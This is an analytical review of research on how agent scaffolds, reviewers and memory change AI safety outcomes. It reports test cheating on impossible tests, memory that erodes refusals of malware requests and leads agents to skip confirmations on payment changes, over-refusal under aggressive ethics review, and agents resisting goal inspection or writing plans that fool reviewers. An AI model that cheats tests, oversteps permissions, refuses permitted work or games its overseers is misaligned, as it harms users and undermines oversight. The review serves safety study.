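Herd suggests addressing blind spots by using different models as reviewers and giving them tools and more elaborate procedures. The search method Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%, so a better procedure can sometimes overcome a blind spot. However, different models learn from much of the same text and may still share some faults. A plan can also sway the reviewer if it contains phrases such as "very safe and beneficial". Herd sees no obvious pressure on a model to write such phrases unless developers train the agent further. If they trained it on the reviewer's verdicts, it could learn to write plans that pass review. Developers will also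 be tempted to loosen a reviewer that blocks too many good plans, and GPT-3.5's tendency to reject its own correct answers suggests that false alarms could be common.

Memory raises a different problem, because it can change what an agent pursues while the stated goal stays the same. In Herd's example, an agent comes to believe that "person" covers any sapient or sentient being, so an instruction to protect people now means something its author may not have intended. A review of memory updates might catch a change as plain as this, or a new sub-goal of hiding a plan from humans, but it is less likely to catch gradual change. For example, a delivery agent might store a series of true notes about customers who didn't mind a late parcel, each of which would pass review, and end up treating every deadline as optional.

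Herd acknowledges that goals in plain language do little to keep an agent's values stable. Instructing the agent to preserve its goals might help, but it could also give the agent a reason to resist inspection, since a user who reads its thoughts might decide to change its goals. Herd recommends review only as one layer among several and doesn't consider it reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised.

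### When the scaffold changes

The arguments so far treat the scaffold as a source of safety, but it can also put a model in situations its safety training didn't prepare it for. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) begins with tests in which a model is told about a situation and asked what it would do. In one test, a babysitter must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. The answers support conclusions about agents only if they carry over to the same model inside a scaffold.

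Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior as an agent. First, the inputs differ. In the questionnaire version of their example, a model learns that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the news is one sentence in a cheerful email about an upgrade, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files, and nobody points out the opportunity or asks a question. Second, the outputs differ, because an agent builds its own sequence of actions, each of which may look harmless, instead of choosing from a short list. Third, an agent acts over many steps and adapts to the results. Fourth, the scaffold changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan and giving it memories.

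They then apply the same reasoning to training. Common alignment training methods compare short text answers given to short prompts, and developers hope the good behaviour will carry over to agents. There is some evidence that it doesn't always. In studies they cite, models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, and standard training made one misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agent tasks.

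Training the model inside a scaffold is the natural remedy, but it may not be enough, because good behaviour learned with one set of components may depend on them. Once a company offers a model to other developers, they can put it in any scaffold, with different memory, tools or planning steps. In one experiment, training on simulated delivery work made a small model less able to benefit from a scaffold whose format wasn't used in training. That experiment measured performance, not alignment, and most of the safety evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite compares a chat with an agent, not one scaffold with another. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the size of the effect as unknown.

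If they are right, safety is a property of a particular model in a particular scaffold, so adding a reflection step or a new memory store is a reason to test again. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want those tests to give agents realistic opportunities to misbehave, in a range of scaffolds. They also propose checking the tests on models deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. If a test fails to catch such a model, we can't rely on it to show that other models are safe.

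## Does measured safety improve when scaffolding is added?

Scaffolding doesn't reliably improve measured safety. In a controlled comparison of about 60,000 answers, two common scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point, and another lowered it by seven. An automated search found scaffolds that helped agents resist far more harmful requests, but it used only one small model and one safety test. There is also good evidence that memory can make agents less safe, even when nobody has tampered with the memory.

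### Different kinds of safety

"Safety" can mean refusing harmful requests, giving truthful answers, avoiding social bias or not pursuing unintended goals. These outcomes can change independently of one another and of task success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do when it tries) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Task success mostly reflects capabilities, while the safety outcomes depend heavily on propensities.

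A higher success rate can be a sign of worse behaviour. ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of these tasks without memory and in 74% when it had its own notes from earlier, legitimate repairs. Measured by passed tests alone, the agent's success rate would appear to have more than doubled with memory.

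### Three scaffolds and four safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 usable answers. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first copy could then revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold split the question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results in a final call.

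The questions came from four tests. BBQ measures social bias with questions about people from different groups, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy test measures whether the model adopts an opinion because the user holds it. The last test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and a model loses points for helping with the harmful ones or refusing the harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, and the overall figure weights each test by its number of answers.

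| Scaffold | All four tests | Change, with 95% interval | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.9 | – | 83.5 | 33.8 |
| ReAct | 75.1 | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 84.4 | 34.1 |
| Critic | 75.0 | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 87.6 | 36.0 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6 | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 64.2 | 34.2 |

Gringras decided before collecting the data to treat any difference within 2 points as negligible. ReAct and the critic met that standard, but map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

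These averages hide large differences between models. Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. The refusal test also combines two outcomes that can move in opposite directions. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%. The test has three times as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so a model that becomes less cautious about everything can get a better score.

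The study tests answers rather than actions. Its ReAct agents used a tool in only about a quarter of runs, and none of the scaffolds had long-term memory. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that send payments or run code for hours. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, but the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points with that model excluded from the analysis.

### How much of the loss came from the format?

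Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it turned multiple-choice questions into sub-questions. The tests of bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were all multiple-choice. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, 75 of the original questions contained answer options, but at most five of the sub-questions at any worker position did. Most workers therefore answered open questions without seeing the options, and the final call had to match their answers to those options.

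Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Of the 1,000 answers, 854 were safe with direct prompting, 681 with map-reduce and 784 with map-reduce plus the options. The share of the loss that the options recovered is

$$\frac{784-681}{854-681} \approx 0.60$$

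This share was 91% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Llama 4. The other 40% can't be attributed to bad reasoning alone, because the added instruction also changed the workers' prompts. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Reasoning step by step about whole questions changed accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same set.

The format of a question can change safety scores even without a scaffold. Five models answered 220 matched questions with and without answer options. Without options, they scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap may come from the difference in scoring. Even so, an unscaffolded model's multiple-choice score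 is not a fair baseline for an agent that answers in its own words.

By contrast, splitting the work made almost no difference when every worker saw the whole question. In the multiple-choice format, direct prompting and this version of the scaffold each gave 772 good answers out of 1,100. In the open format, direct prompting gave 843 and the scaffold gave 837.

The results also depended on how refusals were scored. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals by searching for keywords. Compared with scoring by a language model judge, that method created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, partly because it misclassified an agent's lengthy reasoning as partial compliance.

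### Self-critique and ethical review

Gringras's critic scaffold also tests self-critique, since the same model reviews and revises its own answer. It raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but lowered the bias score by about 7.5, so the overall average barely changed.

The critic lowered the bias score on BBQ, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the half of the questions where the passage gives the answer. In the other half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Accuracy on these questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%.

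A follow-up experiment varied only the review instructions. Six models answered 300 questions from each test, either directly or through a chain of four calls with minimal, moderate or aggressive review instructions. The instructions concerned bias for BBQ and misconceptions for TruthfulQA. The table shows the six models' unweighted average accuracy.

| Review instructions | BBQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|
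| No review | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Minimal | 91.9 | 85.8 |
| Moderate | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Aggressive | 82.8 | 93.1 |

The aggressive bias review is in effect a simple ethics module, and it lowered the bias score of all six models. But when the passage contained the answer, the models said 31.6% of the time that they couldn't tell, up from 9.4% without a review. They had become too cautious, and an assistant that won't repeat what a document plainly says about someone is less useful and no fairer.

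The aggressive misconception review, however, raised the truthfulness of all six models. Self-critique can therefore improve one safety outcome and worsen another, even when each review targets the problem being tested.

The minimal chain serves as a rough placebo because it uses as many calls as the aggressive one but hardly mentions the problem. On average it changed almost nothing, so the content of the instructions seems to matter. The exception was Llama 4, whose truthfulness rose from 69.0% to 79.3% with the minimal chain and to 87.7% with the aggressive one, so more than half of its gain came without a strong instruction. Gringras reports these results as descriptive, without the significance tests planned for them.

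Self-critique did not measurably improve safety on a test of harmful requests. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) reports that the self-critique method Self-Refine gave safe responses 26.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for plain step-by-step reasoning. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the two are indistinguishable.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

Rosser and Foerster's program, AgentBreeder, started its search from seven hand-designed scaffolds, including Self-Refine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new scaffolds as Python code, either by altering an existing one or by combining two. The program tested each new scaffold for capability and safety and grouped it with others of similar design. It kept the scaffolds for which no other in the group was better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Claude then built the next generation from these scaffolds.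 The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Rosser and Foerster ran the search for safer scaffolds three times, with 20 generations of ten new scaffolds in each run. Each run paired the safety test, SaladData, with a different capability test: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge, or GPQA for difficult science questions. SaladData consists of prompts written to draw out unsafe answers, and a language model judged the responses against a list of principles.

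The paper reports an average safety "uplift" of 79.4%. This isn't a gain of 79.4 percentage points. The safest of the original scaffolds scored 40.8% and the selected scaffolds from the three runs scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, so the figure is the average relative increase:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{86.0}{40.8}+\frac{84.4}{40.8}+\frac{49.2}{40.8}\right)-1 \approx 0.794$$

The average gain was 32.4 percentage points. Two runs showed large improvements, but the third run's 8.4-point gain is within the margin of error.

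| Search paired with | Safety | Capability | Best original capability | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 86.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 49.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster's claim that the search maintained or improved capability holds for MMLU and GPQA but not for DROP, where the scaffold with the highest safety score did worse than six of the seven original scaffolds.

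Some scaffolds also scored well on the safety test by refusing almost everything. One from the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on TruthfulQA, which Rosser and Foerster used to check that a scaffold still gave useful answers, and they excluded it from the average. The scaffold chosen in the MMLU run scored about 9 points lower on TruthfulQA than the safest original, so unnecessary refusals may explain part of its safety gain too.

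When Rosser and Foerster changed the objective to reward unsafe answers as well as performance on DROP, the search found a scaffold that gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst original scaffold. The difference is within the margin of error. They suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's resistance to attack than to strengthen it, but their results don't support this. The search for safety changed the score by up to 45 points, while the search for harm changed it by about five, although the harm search ran for half as many generations and the original scaffolds were already so unsafe that they had little room to get worse. When the search rewarded only capability, safety changed little.

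The scaffold that assigns roles to several copies of the model gave unsafe answers 82% of the time in the safety search's tests but only 46.4% in the harm search's tests. This gap is far larger than the reported margins of error, so scores from the two searches may not be comparable.

AgentBreeder shows that a scaffold's design can greatly change how a model responds to harmful prompts, but it doesn't show which component is responsible. The program that wrote the scaffolds had a list of suggestions for improving safety, and each successful scaffold combined several ideas. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing each idea separately.

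### Safety loss from accumulated memory

The results for memory are more worrying. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of software repair and write down strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The attack rate rose less than the refusal rate fell because many answers were neither refusals nor working attacks.

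The strategies need not have been malicious to lower the refusal rate. An agent whose prompt is full of advice on finishing code may be more inclined to finish whatever code someone requests. However, the experiment had no placebo, so irrelevant text of the same length might have had some of the same effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still well below the original level.

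An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. For 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues wrote histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, the history showed that the agent had succeeded with reassurance and breathing exercises, and the agent then offered them to a patient who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged an unsafe rate of 71.8% with these histories and zero without them. The researchers wrote the histories to tempt the agents, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In a simulation where the agent built up its own history, its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began giving refunds too freely.

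Other parts of a scaffold can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a search program to improve an agent's workflow on ordinary programming problems. The resulting workflow wrote three solutions and combined them. With it, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored more detailed programs, including more detailed malware.

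When an agent with memory behaves less safely over time, the cause may be its memory, riskier tasks, or both. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents process emails sent to an Enron employee as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory. To isolate memory's effect, they saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

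In simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, the rate of such violations usually rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% with designs that searched widely through old records, including the one from Generative Agents, but stayed at about 10% to 20% with a short-term memory. In one example, the memory had merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent promised £20,000 to a third employee. The rate generally still rose when the interactions were shuffled, which suggests that the amount of stored content was the main cause.

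These rates overstate the everyday risk, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. On a random sample, the rates were lower but still rose. The measure also ignores violations that memory prevented, so it doesn't show memory's net effect, but a separate comparison on the natural task streams found more total violations with memory than without.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly in a user's files. Each agent had a note describing a workflow that could expose passwords, and the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records to its memory. In all seven combinations of model and software, exposure became more common as the memory grew. The individual rates are imprecise because the test used only 20 requests, but the result suggests that irrelevant memories can reduce safety, which makes the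 lack of a placebo in the coding experiment more important.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues examined what happens when an agent applies a memory too broadly. A user asked the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent could then write a note for future sessions. One note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." The researchers gave these notes to agents facing important decisions, such as changes to a payment system.

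Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes that stated a lesson from an earlier conversation, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Providing the original conversation instead raised the rates less, to between 10% and 60%. This comparison separates the effect of remembering an event from the effect of writing a lesson about it. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, so writing the lesson often introduced the error. On tasks with a batch of decisions, though, the original conversation sometimes raised the rate as much as the note did.

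Notes from emotional conversations also affected the models' judgments. When users had asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems, which it believed the user had written, 55% of the time, up from 21%. When users had complained about careless praise, Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The two kinds of note pushed the models in opposite directions, so their content must have mattered, not just the presence of extra text. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the notes shouldn't apply, so the results show how badly memory can mislead an agent, but not its average effect.

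*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. When an outdated memory contradicted a reliable tool, a model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 18 points of accuracy, but models with 1.7 to 8 billion lost almost none. A memory may do less damage when the agent also has clear evidence against it, which the notes about skipping confirmation didn't provide. *PersistBench* (2026) found that larger models weren't reliably safer in its tests of long-term memory. How well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how well it avoided harmful uses, so a memory system's performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to its safety.

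Warnings in the prompt are unlikely to be enough to protect agents from misleading memories. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents became much less safe as these memories accumulated, and fixed instructions to be careful didn't solve the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues screened the retrieved records before the agent answered. Their monitor caught at least 97% of the cases that would have led to a violation, but raised many false alarms.

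### A decisive safety ablation

None of these experiments includes all the controls needed to show that a psychological component makes an agent safer. For example, to test whether an agent that pays invoices is safer if it reflects before each payment, a developer would need at least four versions of the agent, all using the same model.

| Version | Text added before the payment | Computation |
|---|---|---|
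| Plain agent | None | Normal |
| Plain agent with a larger budget | None | Same as with reflection |
| Placebo | A reflection of equal length from an unrelated task | Same as with reflection |
| Full agent | A reflection on this payment | Same as with reflection |

The placebo can't replace the versions without added text, because irrelevant text may itself make the agent less safe.

Task success complicates the comparison, because an agent that often gets stuck has fewer chances to do harm. The overall rate of harm is the share of runs in which the agent reaches a risky choice, multiplied by the share of those in which it chooses badly. Suppose the plain agent reaches the choice in 40% of runs and chooses badly in 20% of those, while the full agent reaches it in 80% and chooses badly in 15%. The full agent chooses badly less often once it reaches the choice, but it causes harm in 12% of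 all runs, compared with 8% for the plain agent.

The experiment should measure both figures. To compare judgement, the developer can start every version from the same saved state, just before the risky choice. To compare whole runs at equal task success, the developer can adjust each version's budget on a separate set of tasks until the success rates match. Discarding failed runs afterwards wouldn't work, because reflection may affect which runs fail.

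The tests should include harmful requests alongside harmless ones that look similar, so that blanket refusal doesn't count as safety. They should also cover truthfulness, bias and situations where the agent can finish faster by breaking a rule. The developer should report each result separately, since an average could hide the kind of trade-off that Gringras's critic produced. The tests also need at least two scaffolds and several models, because a component that makes one model safer and another more dangerous can have an average effect near zero.

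Measuring a change in how often a rare harm occurs takes many test runs. For example, detecting a fall in the rate of improper payments from 2% to 1%, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 2,300 independent runs per version. For a component that changes over time, such as memory, the developer would also need to repeat the tests on saved copies of different sizes and count both the harms it prevents and those it causes.

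The same design would work for other components, with a different placebo for each. A self-model could receive another agent's reliability estimates. An emotion module could attach its usual labels to the wrong events, and equally long formatting rules could replace an ethics module.
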